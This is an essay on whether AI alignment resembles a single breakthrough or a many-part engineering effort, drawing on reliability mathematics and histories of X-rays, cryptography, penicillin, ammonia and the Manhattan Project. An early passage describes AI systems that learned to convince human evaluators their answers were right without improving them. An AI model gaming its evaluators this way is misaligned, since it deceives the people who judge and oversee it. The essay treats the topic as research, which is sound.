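# Single discoveries and systems integration: two patterns of success in science and engineering, and which one AI alignment would follow

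## What it means for success to rest on one idea or on every part working

Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in 1895 with apparatus that many physics laboratories already owned, and within months doctors were using them to photograph broken bones. NASA landed people on the Moon in 1969 only after building a rocket, a guidance computer, a heat shield, spacesuits and many other systems, and a fault in any one of many parts could have killed the crew.

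Achievements in science and engineering tend towards one of two patterns. In a single-discovery success, one idea or finding removes the main obstacle and the remaining work is routine. In a systems-integration success, many separately developed parts must each work and also work together. Many achievements fall between the two.

The distinction matters for AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems, including ones more capable than people, reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. If solving alignment would be like discovering X-rays, researchers should mostly look for the missing idea. If it would be more like landing on the Moon, even a brilliant idea would leave most of the work undone, and neglecting a single part could make the whole effort fail.

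### The alignment problem

Developers train modern AI systems instead of writing out their behaviour rule by rule, and they cannot fully predict what the training will produce. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a large review of research on advanced AI, defines a misaligned system as one with a propensity to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of its developers, its users, particular communities or society as a whole, depending on the context.

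Misalignment can arise when the goal developers set only approximates the one they had in mind. In one experiment, researchers gave AI systems feedback on their answers, and the systems got better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were right without getting better at answering. Misalignment can also arise when a system learns the wrong goal from good training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same spot, and when they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old spot.

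The current standard remedy is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People judge a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and developers use those predictions to train the first model to produce outputs people like. Dung and Mai (2025) point out in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that this works only as far as the human judges can recognise good work, which becomes a serious limitation once the model is better at the task than they are.

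Researchers disagree about how much of the alignment problem remains. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. The researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports both changes of mind but concludes that some of the biggest problems are far from solved. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also treats alignment as an open scientific problem.

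Definitions also differ over whose wishes count. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), a paper on the risks of companies handing their AI research to AI systems, describes alignment as a match with human values or interests. A technique that reliably made a system follow its developer's intentions might be a complete solution under a narrow definition but only one component under a broad one, so some of the disagreement about which pattern alignment would follow is disagreement about what "alignment" means.

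### What was missing, and what a failure costs

Comparisons between single discoveries and systems integration often treat two separate questions as one. The first is whether a project initially lacked an idea that nobody had yet or the execution of ideas that people already understood. The second is how the failure of a single part affects the whole.

The basic theory behind the Moon landing was old. *How hard a problem is alignment*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, roughly estimates that the early pioneers and theorists of rocketry put in 250 to 350 person-years between 1903 and 1945, while NASA's work from 1958 to 1972 took 3.2 to 3.6 million, a ratio of about one to ten thousand. These figures are guesses, and hours of labour are a poor measure of difficulty, but only an enormous error would reverse the comparison.

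Execution can also require many discoveries. *An extended rocket alignment analogy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that theory was necessary for a Moon landing but still left a host of problems, many of them at least as hard, including rocket fuel, materials that could survive the heat of re-entry, and communication with the craft in flight. The landing was a systems-integration success because no single discovery would have been enough.

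People do not always recognise the missing idea when it first appears. Richard Ngo, in *Solving hard scientific problems usually requires compelling insights*, separates scientific problems, which usually yield to an insight that people can recognise as compelling, from engineering problems, which may not need one. But he also lists cases where the insight was hard to recognise. Physicists first regarded quantisation, the assumption that energy comes in fixed lumps, as a hack to make their equations work. Someone who saw Alan Turing's formal model of computation before Turing had shown that it could carry out any interesting procedure would have had good reason to be unsure about it. Judgements that "the idea was already there" therefore depend heavily on hindsight.

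Whether a project needs a new discovery does not determine how much a failed part matters. The atomic bomb depended on the discovery of nuclear fission, and also on a device in which everything had to work. Drilling for oil in a well-mapped region needs no new idea, and nine dry wells out of ten may not matter if the tenth strikes oil.

### Series and parallel systems

Engineers use simple mathematics to describe the effects of failure. *A brief history of reliability* (Høyland and Rausand, 1994) traces part of it to the German V-1 missile of the Second World War. The builders tried hard to use high-quality parts, but the first ten missiles all failed, either exploding on the launch pad or coming down early in the English Channel. Robert Lusser analysed the missile and derived what engineers now call the product law.

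The law applies to a series system, which fails if any one of its parts fails. If there are *n* parts, each works with probability *p*, and the parts are independent of one another, then

P(the system works) = p × p × … × p = p^n.

With 100 parts that each work 99% of the time, the system works with probability 0.99^100, or about 0.37. Raising every part to 99.9% brings the system to 0.90. For the system to reach 99%, every part must work about 99.99% of the time. This is why the V-1 was unreliable despite having good parts. A series system, which needs every part to work, is usually less reliable than its least reliable part, because each of the other parts adds some risk.

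A parallel system works if any one of its parts works, so it fails only when all of them fail. With the same assumptions,

P(the system works) = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If three independent attempts each have a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7³, or about 0.66. The arrangement of parts can matter more than their quality. *OM Calculating Reliability for Parallel and Serial Systems*, a university teaching page, calculates that three components with reliabilities of 0.97, 0.99 and 0.98 have a combined reliability of 0.94 in series, where all must work, and 0.999994 in parallel, where one is enough.

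Some systems fall between series and parallel. NIST's *How can you evaluate reliability from the "bottom-up"* describes systems that need at least *r* of their *n* identical components, and systems with a spare that stays switched off until something breaks. Repeated attempts can also change the structure. A series system with a 0.37 chance of working will probably fail on a single try, but ten independent tries would succeed at least once with probability 0.99. If the first nine failures are tolerable, each try is one branch of a parallel system.

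Large programmes usually combine both structures. Suppose a programme needs nine ordinary parts, each with a 0.95 chance of working, and must also solve one hard problem, which it attacks by three independent routes with a 0.5 chance each. The chance that all nine parts work is 0.95^9, or about 0.63. The chance that at least one route succeeds is 1 − 0.5³, or 0.875. The programme needs both, so its chance of success is 0.63 × 0.875, or about 0.55. The table shows how that chance changes if the programme has only one route, better parts, or both.

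| Nine ordinary parts | Routes to the hard problem | All nine parts work | Hard problem solved | Programme succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 each | three | 0.63 | 0.875 | 0.55 |
| 0.95 each | one | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 0.99 each | three | 0.91 | 0.875 | 0.80 |
| 0.99 each | one | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

In the weakest programme, with one route and parts at 0.95, adding two routes raises the chance of success more (to 0.55) than improving the parts does (to 0.46). Once three routes are running, more routes help very little. Even an unlimited number could not raise the chance above 0.63 with the same parts, whereas better parts raise it to 0.80. The main constraint therefore shifts from the routes to the parts, so somebody who watched only the early years of such a programme might reasonably conclude that success depended entirely on the hard problem, while somebody who arrived later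 might conclude that it depended entirely on careful engineering.

### When the parts share a cause

These calculations assume that parts fail independently, so learning that one has failed gives no information about whether another has. TU Berlin's course notes *System Reliability* stress that this is a modelling assumption, not a law of nature. Two components on the same power supply are not independent, because one electrical fault stops both.

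According to the notes, the standard formulas are too optimistic when failures share a cause. That is true of parallel systems, where a shared cause can disable the backups too. For series systems, the formulas are too pessimistic. If nine parts, each with a 0.95 probability of working, always worked or failed together, all nine would work with probability 0.95, not the 0.63 that the formula gives.

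A common-cause failure occurs when several supposedly independent parts fail for the same reason. The University of Idaho's *Common cause failures* lists vibration, temperature, contamination, miscalibration and poor maintenance among the typical causes. A shared cause brings back the single point of failure that the backups were meant to remove.

Analysts in the nuclear industry use probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates a system's chance of failure from the failure chances of its parts, so the industry records how often parts fail together from a common cause. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 164 common-cause events at US nuclear plants from 1997 to 2001, or about 33 a year, and 13 from 2017 to 2020, or about three a year. Common-cause failures can evidently become much rarer, although the paper discusses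 the decline mostly as a shortage of data for statisticians.

Even rare shared failures can account for most of the risk. Ma and colleagues estimate that when motor-driven pumps fail to start, about 1% of the failures take out two pumps together. Suppose a single pump fails to start once in a thousand attempts. If a plant has two pumps and their failures are independent, both will fail about once in a million attempts. With the 1% of shared failures included, both will fail about once in a hundred thousand attempts, or about ten times as often. Buying a more reliable pump would not necessarily remove the shared cause.

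The three research routes in the mixed example could have the same problem. Suppose all three depend on one premise that has a 0.6 chance of being true. If it is true, each route independently has a five-in-six chance of success, and if it is false, all three fail. Each route still has a 0.5 chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds drops from 0.875 to about 0.60. The programme's chance of success drops from 0.55 to 0.38, not far above the 0.32 it would have with a single route.

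Dung and Mai apply the same reasoning to AI safety. They contrast an older, "unitary" approach, which looks for one extremely dependable technique, with defence in depth, which layers several imperfect safeguards so that one may catch what another misses. For example, an AI company might train a model to refuse dangerous requests and also filter its inputs and outputs. With ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time, where harm requires all ten to fail at once, the chance of harm is one in ten billion if the failures are independent. If the safeguards always fail together, the chance is still one in ten, and a single technique that failed 1% of the time would be safer.

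Layered defence is easy to confuse with systems integration because both involve many parts, but their structures are opposites. Layers against the same danger form a parallel system, in which one working layer is enough, while a spacecraft's engine and heat shield form a series system, in which both must work. "Alignment will need many techniques" could describe either structure, and the two would require very different plans. Both can also apply, since a system may have several layers against each danger and still have to survive every danger it meets.

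### Weakest links, best shots and a test for historical cases

In economics, *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) distinguishes weakest-link public goods, whose supply depends on the smallest individual contribution, from best-shot public goods, whose supply depends on the largest. A weakest-link case is a chain in which each person is responsible for one link, and a best-shot case is many people competing for a single overwhelming prize. The search for one missing idea is close to a best-shot structure, because one research group's success is enough even if nineteen others fail. A crewed spacecraft is close to a weakest-link structure, since better work by the engine team cannot make up for a bad seal elsewhere.

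For most historical achievements nobody knows the probabilities, so they can't be sorted directly by calculation. It helps to ask, for each part other than the celebrated idea, what would have happened if the idea had come but that part had failed. If Röntgen's glass tube had cracked, he could have fitted another. The lunar lander had only one engine to lift it off the Moon, and if that engine had failed to fire, two astronauts would have died there.

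## Case histories of discoveries: when one idea was enough and when it was not

Famous ideas vary widely in how much they depend on the parts around them, as the histories of X-rays, public-key cryptography, penicillin and ammonia synthesis show.

### X-rays

In November 1895 Röntgen, a physicist in Würzburg, was sending electrical discharges through a glass tube that held almost no air. He had covered the tube with black paper, yet a nearby screen painted with a fluorescent chemical lit up. His equipment, described in *On a New Kind of Rays*, included a large induction coil to produce high voltages, a vacuum tube of a kind other physicists had designed, the screen, and ordinary photographic plates. The rays passed through a book of a thousand pages and two packs of cards. When he held a hand in front of the screen, he saw the shadow of its bones.

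News of Röntgen's X-rays spread within days. *Spectacular rediscovery of the original prints of radiographs Roentgen sent to Lorentz* (Zonneveld, 2020) describes how he posted prints of his radiographs to a few leading scientists on 1 January 1896. One of them, in Vienna, showed his set to a younger physicist whose father edited a newspaper, and the paper ran the story on 5 January. On 11 January John Hall-Edwards, a doctor in Birmingham, used X-rays on a patient.

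American doctors followed within weeks. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Medical X-Rays* (1994) dates the first diagnostic X-ray in the United States to 3 February, when two brothers, a medical professor and an astronomer, photographed the broken wrist of a boy who had fallen while skating. They worked in a college physics laboratory and used a 20-minute exposure. The local hospital did not acquire a manufactured machine until 1903, according to Dartmouth Medicine's *X-ceptional impact*. In *Roentgen's Discovery* (1896), Cattell told doctors that the whole apparatus need not cost more than $50 and that hospitals could use it at once.

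Arthur Goodspeed had the equipment to discover X-rays, and even an X-ray image, almost six years before Röntgen announced his discovery, but he lacked the idea that an unknown kind of ray had made the image. In February 1890 Goodspeed, a physicist at the University of Pennsylvania, was experimenting with a vacuum tube near some coins and unexposed photographic plates. A shadowy shape appeared on one of the plates, and he complained to the supplier. According to World History Encyclopedia, he filed the picture away and understood it only when Röntgen made his announcement.

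Routine use of X-rays took much longer. Howell (2016), in *Early Clinical Use of the X-Ray*, sampled 400 case records from the Pennsylvania Hospital in Philadelphia for each of four years. The hospital bought a machine in 1897, and by 1900 medical writers widely agreed that X-rays were the best way to diagnose fractures. Yet the hospital X-rayed only about 9% of its fracture patients that year. The share rose to 50% in 1909 and 100% in 1920. The samples contain few fractures, so the true figure for 1909 could be from 26% to 74%, but the rise is clear.

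Howell also found that patients in the early years waited 10 to 12 days on average for their X-ray. By then, he infers, doctors had already chosen the treatment and wanted to see what the fracture looked like. The hospital made X-rays routine after it gave the machine to a full-time specialist in 1912, with his own department and a share of the fees, and after it adopted standard forms for recording test results. These changes affected how often doctors used X-rays more than whether X-rays worked, since a hospital with no radiology department could still get a picture of a broken bone.

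X-rays made bones easy to see, but the harm they did was harder to notice. In February 1896 the physicist John Daniel agreed to look for a bullet in a child's head. Vanderbilt University's *Looking Back* (2012) recounts that his colleague William Dudley volunteered to be X-rayed first as a safety test. About three weeks later, Dudley's hair fell out where the rays had hit.

*Early X-ray workers* (Kemerink, van Engelshoven et al., 2015) estimates that people who began working with X-rays in 1896 had a 10–25% chance of eventually dying from the radiation, though it calls the figures for 1896 somewhat speculative. The risk was 1–2% for those who started between 1900 and 1908, and close to zero by 1935. Victims of skin cancer died on average 30 years after they first used X-rays. According to *Hazards of ionising radiation* (Doll, 1995), nobody began to quantify the risks in humans until half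 a century after X-rays were discovered.

X-rays are therefore a qualified single-discovery success. Anyone could confirm the benefit in an afternoon, but the harm took decades to measure. Radiology survived the mistake because it harmed people one at a time, and later workers could learn from it.

### Public-key cryptography

Cryptography is the use of mathematics to keep messages private and to prove who sent them. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a key, a piece of secret information that both scrambled and unscrambled the messages. They had to send the key by a secure route, such as a courier. Each pair needed a separate key, so a network of *n* people needed n(n − 1)/2 keys, or about 500 billion for a million people.

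Diffie and Hellman (1976), in *New Directions in Cryptography*, showed how two strangers could agree on a secret while an eavesdropper listened to everything they sent. Everyone knows a prime number *q* and a starting number *a*. Each person picks a secret number *x* and publishes

y = a^x mod q,

which is the remainder after dividing a^x by q. To talk to Bob, Alice takes his published number and raises it to the power of her own secret number, again keeping only the remainder. Bob does the same with her published number. Both arrive at the same result, because a^(x_Alice × x_Bob) does not depend on who applied which power first.

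In an example with q = 23 and a = 5, Alice picks 6 and publishes 5^6 mod 23 = 8. Bob picks 15 and publishes 5^15 mod 23 = 19. Alice then computes 19^6 mod 23 = 2, and Bob computes 8^15 mod 23 = 2, so they share a number that neither of them sent.

The eavesdropper sees 23, 5, 8 and 19. The obvious way to find the shared number is to work out which power of 5 leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 23, which is called the discrete logarithm problem. With numbers this small, she can try every possibility. Diffie and Hellman calculated that with a 200-bit prime, Alice and Bob would need at most 400 multiplications for each step, while the best method they knew for the eavesdropper would need about 10^30 operations.

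Their idea left gaps. They wanted a system in which anyone could encrypt a message with a person's public key but only that person could decrypt it, and they called this problem "still largely open". *Some Quotes*, a page of reactions to the paper, includes a reviewer who "was unconvinced" by their techniques.

A year later Rivest, Shamir and Adleman supplied what was missing in *A Method for Obtaining Digital Signatures and Public-key Cryptosystems*. In their system, now called RSA, Bob multiplies two secret primes to get a number *n*, then publishes *n* and an exponent *e*. Alice encrypts a message *m* by computing m^e mod n. Bob decrypts it by raising the encrypted message to a secret power *d*, mod n. He can calculate *d* easily because he knows the two primes. Suppose his primes are 3 and 11, so that n = 33, with e = 3 and d = 7. The message 4 becomes 4^3 mod 33 = 31, and 31^7 mod 33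 gives back 4. The obvious way for anyone else to find *d* is to factor *n*, but nobody has published a practical way to find *d* on ordinary computers, by factoring or otherwise, when the primes are large and properly chosen.

A secure system needed more than these two methods. Diffie and Hellman stressed that nobody must be able to tamper with the public list of keys. If an attacker replaces Bob's key with her own, Alice will unknowingly encrypt her messages for the attacker. Websites now deal with this through certificates, in which a trusted organisation vouches that a key belongs to a particular site. The users' computers must also generate unpredictable numbers and keep them secret, and the software must do exactly what the mathematics requires.

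The Heartbleed bug came from a missing check in OpenSSL, a free software library that many websites use to encrypt their connections. One feature let a computer check whether another was still there by sending it a short message to echo back. The request contained the message and a number giving its length, and OpenSSL did not check that the number was right. An attacker could send a tiny message, state that it was about 64,000 bytes long, and receive the message plus whatever lay next to it in the server's memory, which could include passwords or the site's private key.

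Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues estimate in *The Matter of Heartbleed* that 24–55% of popular websites using encryption were vulnerable to the bug when the OpenSSL team disclosed it in April 2014. The faulty version had been in circulation for two years. The fix was a simple length check, but 3% of popular websites using encryption were still vulnerable almost two months later.

Repairing the software was not enough either, since an attacker might already have copied a site's private key. Among sites still vulnerable 48 hours after the disclosure, only 10% replaced their certificates within the next month, and 14% of those kept the same private key, which made the replacement useless. The mathematics was sound throughout, and Durumeric and colleagues traced only two of the earlier serious flaws that OpenSSL had documented to weaknesses in the protocol, the agreed sequence of messages, and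 the rest to errors in implementation.

In public-key cryptography, Diffie and Hellman's single discovery removed the main obstacle to private conversation between strangers. But keeping a particular conversation private is closer to a series system, because an attacker needs only one flaw, whether in the list of keys, the random numbers or the code.

### When the idea itself fails

If everything rests on one idea, a fault in that idea can make everything fail at once. Diffie and Hellman wrote that a fast enough way to compute discrete logarithms would break their system. They assumed for the time being that the best known method was close to the best possible, but within a few years mathematicians had found much faster ones. The idea survived because users could choose larger primes. The original scheme now needs primes of at least 2,048 bits, ten times the length in Diffie and Hellman's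 example.

In 2026 AI systems began to find weaknesses too. In July, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that one of the AI company's models had found improved attacks on two algorithms. Neither attack put systems in everyday use at risk.

In December, Anthropic (2026) reported a more serious finding in a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at the two companies, testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies did not publish their methods. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US government's standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers and relies on different mathematics.

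Better code could not have prevented a weakness of this kind, and every system built on the affected mathematics shares it. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum methods in the first half of 2027, rather than several years from now. Some software already combines an older method with a post-quantum one so that an attacker has to break both, which turns a single point of failure into a small parallel system.

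The 2026 findings also show that a break can be much easier to demonstrate than a cipher's safety. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that anyone can verify a complete break by running the attacker's code and seeing whether it recovers the key. Smaller speed-ups are much harder to check. No comparable test can show that a cipher is safe. Cryptographers trust a method because capable people have tried for years to break it and failed, so that trust is only as good as the people, or now the machines, that have tried.

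### Penicillin

Doctors still had no usable drug more than a decade after Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin, though the discovery is often told as a story much like Röntgen's. In September 1928 Fleming, a bacteriologist at St Mary's Hospital in London, noticed that mould had contaminated one of his culture dishes and that the bacteria around it were dissolving. He grew the mould in broth and found that the broth stopped many dangerous bacteria from growing, even when diluted several hundred times, and that it did not poison a healthy rabbit or mouse. He published these results in 1929.

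Penicillin was scarce and broke down easily. Fleming's assistants, Stuart Craddock and Frederick Ridley, concentrated it, but it soon lost its strength. Craddock also found that it disappeared from a rabbit's blood within about half an hour but took hours to kill bacteria in a dish, which made it look useless as an injected drug. Fleming never tried it on an infected animal. In the early 1930s, the biochemist Harold Raistrick dissolved penicillin in ether but lost it when he evaporated the ether. In Sheffield, the doctor Cecil Paine cured eye infections in babies with crude mould broth in 1930. He found his supply of the mould unreliable, turned to other work and did not publish.

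In 1939 Howard Florey and Ernst Chain took up the problem at Oxford. Their colleague Norman Heatley found the step Raistrick had lacked. He acidified the broth so that the penicillin would move into a solvent, then shook the solvent with slightly alkaline water, which drew the penicillin back out in a more stable form. Freeze-drying left a brown powder. On 25 May 1940 the team infected eight mice with a lethal dose of bacteria and gave penicillin to four of them. By the next morning only the four treated mice were alive.

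A person weighs roughly 3,000 times as much as a mouse and needs far more penicillin. In February 1941 the Oxford team treated Albert Alexander, a policeman dying of an infection that had spread across his face and into his lungs. He improved within days. The team extracted penicillin from his urine to use again, but they ran out after five days, and he died in March. He had received about 220,000 units. A unit is a standard measure of the drug's power to stop bacteria. Fleming's mould produced about 2 units per millilitre of broth, so Alexander's treatment took the equivalent of at least 110 litres, before counting losses in purification.

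Florey and Heatley went to the United States that summer to look for help with production. At a government laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, researchers fed the mould on corn steep liquor, a by-product of making starch, which increased the yield several times over. They also tested moulds from many places, and the best one came from a rotting cantaloupe in a local market. It gave about 100 units of penicillin per millilitre, and a natural variant gave 250. Other researchers then exposed the mould to X-rays and ultraviolet light and picked out the mutants that made the most penicillin, which raised the yield to about 500 and then 900. At that yield, Alexander's whole treatment would have fitted into a quarter of a litre.

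Production had to change as well. At first the mould grew only on the surface of the broth, in shallow trays, flasks and bedpans. To grow it throughout a large tank, engineers had to find strains that would live submerged. They also had to stir the broth and blow in air without letting in microbes that might ruin the batch. The drug company Pfizer opened a plant with fourteen tanks of about 28,000 litres each in March 1944. American penicillin output rose from 21 billion units in 1943 to 6.8 trillion in 1945.

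For ten years after Fleming's discovery, attempts to purify penicillin failed and there was no drug. If the search for better strains had also failed, penicillin would probably have remained a treatment for a few patients. Not every line of work was essential, however. During the war, hundreds of British and American chemists tried to build penicillin from simple chemicals and found no practical way to do so. The chemist John Sheehan succeeded in 1957. The wartime failure did the programme little harm because the fermentation tanks were already working. Fermentation and chemical synthesis were parallel routes, so only one had to succeed, but the steps within fermentation were in series, so all of them had to.

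### Ammonia synthesis

Plants need nitrogen, and although the air is mostly nitrogen, plants cannot use it in that form. By 1900 farmers relied heavily on nitrate from deposits in Chile, which many chemists expected to run out. The obvious alternative was to combine nitrogen with hydrogen:

N₂ + 3H₂ ⇌ 2NH₃.

The double arrow means the reaction runs both ways. The forward reaction gives off heat, so a low temperature favours ammonia, but at low temperatures the gases hardly react. Heating speeds up the reaction but also breaks up the ammonia. High pressure pushes the balance back towards ammonia, because four molecules of gas become two.

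Fritz Haber, a chemist in Karlsruhe, found conditions under which the compromise was good enough. He and his assistant Robert Le Rossignol built a small apparatus that ran at around 175 times atmospheric pressure and over 500°C. They used osmium as the catalyst, which sped up the reaction without being used up. Only a small fraction of the gas turned into ammonia on each pass, so they cooled the gas to collect liquid ammonia and sent the rest round again. On 2 July 1909 they ran the apparatus for hours in front of visitors from the chemical company BASF, and ammonia dripped out steadily. Taken alone, this work looks like a single discovery.

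BASF then had to find another catalyst, since osmium was too rare for industrial use. Alwin Mittasch, who had watched the demonstration, set up small test reactors in which his team could swap samples quickly, and by early 1912 they had run about 6,500 tests on some 2,500 materials. Early on, a sample of Swedish iron ore worked surprisingly well, whereas pure iron did not. Mittasch concluded that small impurities were responsible and worked out which ones helped. The final catalyst was iron with a little aluminium oxide, potassium and calcium.

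The search was a best-shot problem, since one good catalyst was enough and the 2,499 failures only took time. If, for illustration, each sample had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being good enough, the search would succeed with probability 0.10 after 100 samples and 0.92 after 2,500, so persistence could largely substitute for insight.

Carl Bosch, the engineer in charge, built the reactor from steel tubes that could hold the pressure, but they burst after about 80 hours. Hydrogen was seeping into the hot steel and reacting with the carbon that gave it strength. In 1911, Bosch solved this by giving the reactor two layers. A lining of soft iron, which has almost no carbon for hydrogen to react with, kept the gas in. A strong steel jacket around it carried the pressure, and small holes drilled through the jacket let out hydrogen that leaked through the lining before it could damage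 the steel.

Bosch's team also had to make hydrogen cheaply and in huge quantities, build compressors that could run for months, and remove the traces of sulphur and carbon monoxide that would ruin Mittasch's catalyst. The last requirement is typical of systems integration, because a catalyst that worked perfectly in the laboratory would have failed in the plant if the gas had not been cleaned properly.

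The plant at Oppau, near Ludwigshafen, opened in September 1913, a little over four years after the demonstration, and could produce around 30 tonnes of ammonia a day. Haber received a Nobel Prize for the synthesis, and Bosch later shared another for developing high-pressure methods in chemistry. If Bosch's reactor had failed, Haber's laboratory synthesis would not have led to fertiliser.

### What the pure cases have in common

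X-rays differed from penicillin and ammonia partly because people already had the tools to use them. Nobody in 1929 owned a machine for purifying penicillin, and nobody in 1909 owned a reactor that could hold hot hydrogen at high pressure for a year. How much an idea accomplishes by itself depends at least as much on the surrounding technology as on the idea. Public-key cryptography would have had little practical use in 1900. Diffie and Hellman themselves cited cheap digital hardware as the reason its time had come.

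Quick checking also matters, but penicillin and ammonia show that it is not sufficient. Four living mice and a steady drip of ammonia were as convincing as an X-ray picture of a hand, but they confirmed only that the effects were real. It was still unclear whether anyone could produce either substance at scale. The X-ray demonstration was already nearly the useful product, so someone who had checked the discovery could also use it.

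Mistakes in use must also be survivable. A blurred X-ray could be taken again. Burst tubes did not end the ammonia project, because Bosch's team expected trouble and tested the tubes behind protective walls. An industry can also survive a mistake that kills people nearby. In September 1921, workers at Oppau used explosives to loosen a hardened heap of fertiliser, as they had done thousands of times. The heap exploded and killed more than 500 people, but the ammonia industry continued.

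These features suggest that AI alignment would have to meet three conditions to be a pure case. Researchers would need to be able to tell soon after finding a technique that it worked on the systems that matter, not just in a small demonstration. The technique would have to fit the way companies already train AI systems. Mistakes in applying it would have to be small enough to notice and correct. Public-key cryptography may be the most instructive of the four cases because it easily meets the second condition but has trouble with the other two. Two computers can confirm at once that they hold the same key, but they can't confirm that nobody else has it, and they can't make a leaked key secret again.

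### What case histories cannot show

These four cases are famous because they succeeded, which makes them a poor sample. Textbooks cover X-rays and nuclear fission and mostly leave out the ideas that looked just as promising and led nowhere. In 1903, the French physicist René Blondlot announced another new kind of radiation, which he called N-rays. Dozens of scientists reported seeing its effects, usually a slight brightening of a faint spark or glowing screen. The American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory in 1904 and secretly removed a prism the experiment depended on, but the observers kept reporting the same readings. The rays did not exist, yet in 1903 a person who reasoned from Röntgen's example could easily have expected them to bring a second revolution in medicine.

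Credit also goes to one name, which makes achievements look more like single discoveries than they were. In public-key cryptography, for example, James Ellis, Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson worked out the main ideas in secret at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, several years before those ideas appeared in American papers. The agency did not reveal this until 1997.

Even credit for GCHQ's secret work on public-key cryptography is hard to divide. NSA's tribute *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson* credits Ellis with the 1973 system based on factoring. Most accounts credit Cocks, including an O'Reilly textbook that describes his system as a variant of RSA. Diffie accepts that the British invented the idea in parallel, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*. Ralph Merkle, then a student in California, had also been working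 independently on how two people could agree on a key in public, and Diffie and Hellman cited him.

The sociologist Robert Merton argued that such coincidences are the normal pattern in science. He and Elinor Barber had examined 264 discoveries that two or more people made independently, and he reported the results in a 1961 paper, *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery*. Of these discoveries, 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three, 17 had four, and the rest had five or more. Merton thought that even when a discovery had only one known author, other scientists had often been doing the same work but abandoned it once they saw that somebody had published first.

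Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, offered a simple model of this pattern in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). Imagine a thousand people in blindfolds who each reach into a tree with a thousand apples and grab one at random. The number of hands on each apple follows a Poisson distribution with an average of one, so the chance that exactly *k* people grab a given apple is

P(k) = e^(−1) / k!.

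On average, two people will grab the same apple 184 times, three people 61 times and four people 15 times, which is close to Merton's 179, 51 and 17. But the model also predicts that nobody touches 368 of the apples. If discovery worked like this, people would make many discoveries more than once and still miss more than a third of the available ones. With twice as many people, about 14% of the apples would go untouched. The fit is suggestive at best, since nobody can count the discoveries that no one made, and Merton's list depends on judgements about when two findings are the same.

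The law professor Mark Lemley took the argument further in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2012), arguing that almost every significant new technology was invented independently by two or more teams at about the same time, and that inventors mostly improve on earlier work. On his account, others had already developed the light bulb, and Thomas Edison found a better filament for it. Lemley allowed for exceptions, many of which he thought came from accidents, as Fleming's discovery did.

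John Howells and Ron Katznelson replied that Lemley had misread the history of several of his examples. They argued that he treated rival efforts as equivalent to the famous invention when the rivals had not made it practical, or had done so only after the pioneer. For example, whether Edison's lamp was "an improvement" or "the invention" depends on whether one thinks the hard part was making a filament glow or making one that would last and could run cheaply from a central power station.

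Merton and Lemley may be right about who makes discoveries, but that does not settle how much a discovery accomplishes. Four groups arrived at some form of public-key cryptography, yet without the idea strangers still could not have exchanged keys in public. Haber also had competitors, among them the chemist Walther Nernst, and Bosch would have faced the same brittle steel if Nernst had succeeded first. Multiple discovery mainly changes the risk in the search, because one group's failure matters much less when several are close to the same idea.

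## The Manhattan Project: one discovery, parallel routes and a device that had to work

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, combined both patterns. It began with a single discovery, nuclear fission, without which the bomb would have been impossible. Turning that discovery into a weapon took six and a half years, about two billion dollars and hundreds of thousands of people.

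### Fission and the estimate that made a bomb plausible

In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed hopes of harnessing atomic energy as "moonshine". *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), an official US government history, explains that this seemed reasonable because physicists were firing protons at atoms, and only about one in a million hit a nucleus. Protons and nuclei are both positively charged, so they repel each other.

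In 1934 the Italian physicist Enrico Fermi fired neutrons, which have no charge, at uranium and split its nuclei without realising it, much as Goodspeed had made an X-ray picture without knowing what it was. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, two chemists in Berlin, found that uranium treated this way produced barium, an element little more than half as heavy. Their former colleague Lise Meitner, who had fled the Nazis, and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the nucleus had broken in two and released an enormous amount of energy. Frisch named the process fission.

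News of fission spread almost as fast as news of Röntgen's discovery had. Frisch told the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who was about to leave for New York. Bohr landed on 16 January 1939, and ten days later he described the discovery at a conference in Washington. Several American laboratories detected fission within days, because they already had the neutron sources and instruments.

Fission also released more neutrons, which could split more nuclei in a chain reaction, but this did not mean that anyone could build a bomb. By March 1940 American physicists had shown that the useful form of uranium was uranium-235, which makes up only one atom in 140 of the natural metal. Nobody had enough of it to experiment with. In 1939 Fermi saw "little likelihood of an atomic bomb", and an American review in May 1941 did not expect one before 1945.

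The missing piece was an estimate of how much pure uranium-235 a bomb would need. In 1940 Frisch, by then in Birmingham, and his fellow refugee Rudolf Peierls estimated that it was far less than physicists had assumed. The British government set up a committee, codenamed MAUD, to investigate. It reported in July 1941 that existing aircraft could carry such a bomb and that one could be ready in about two years. Gosling credits the report with turning the American effort from a modest research programme into a serious attempt to build a weapon.

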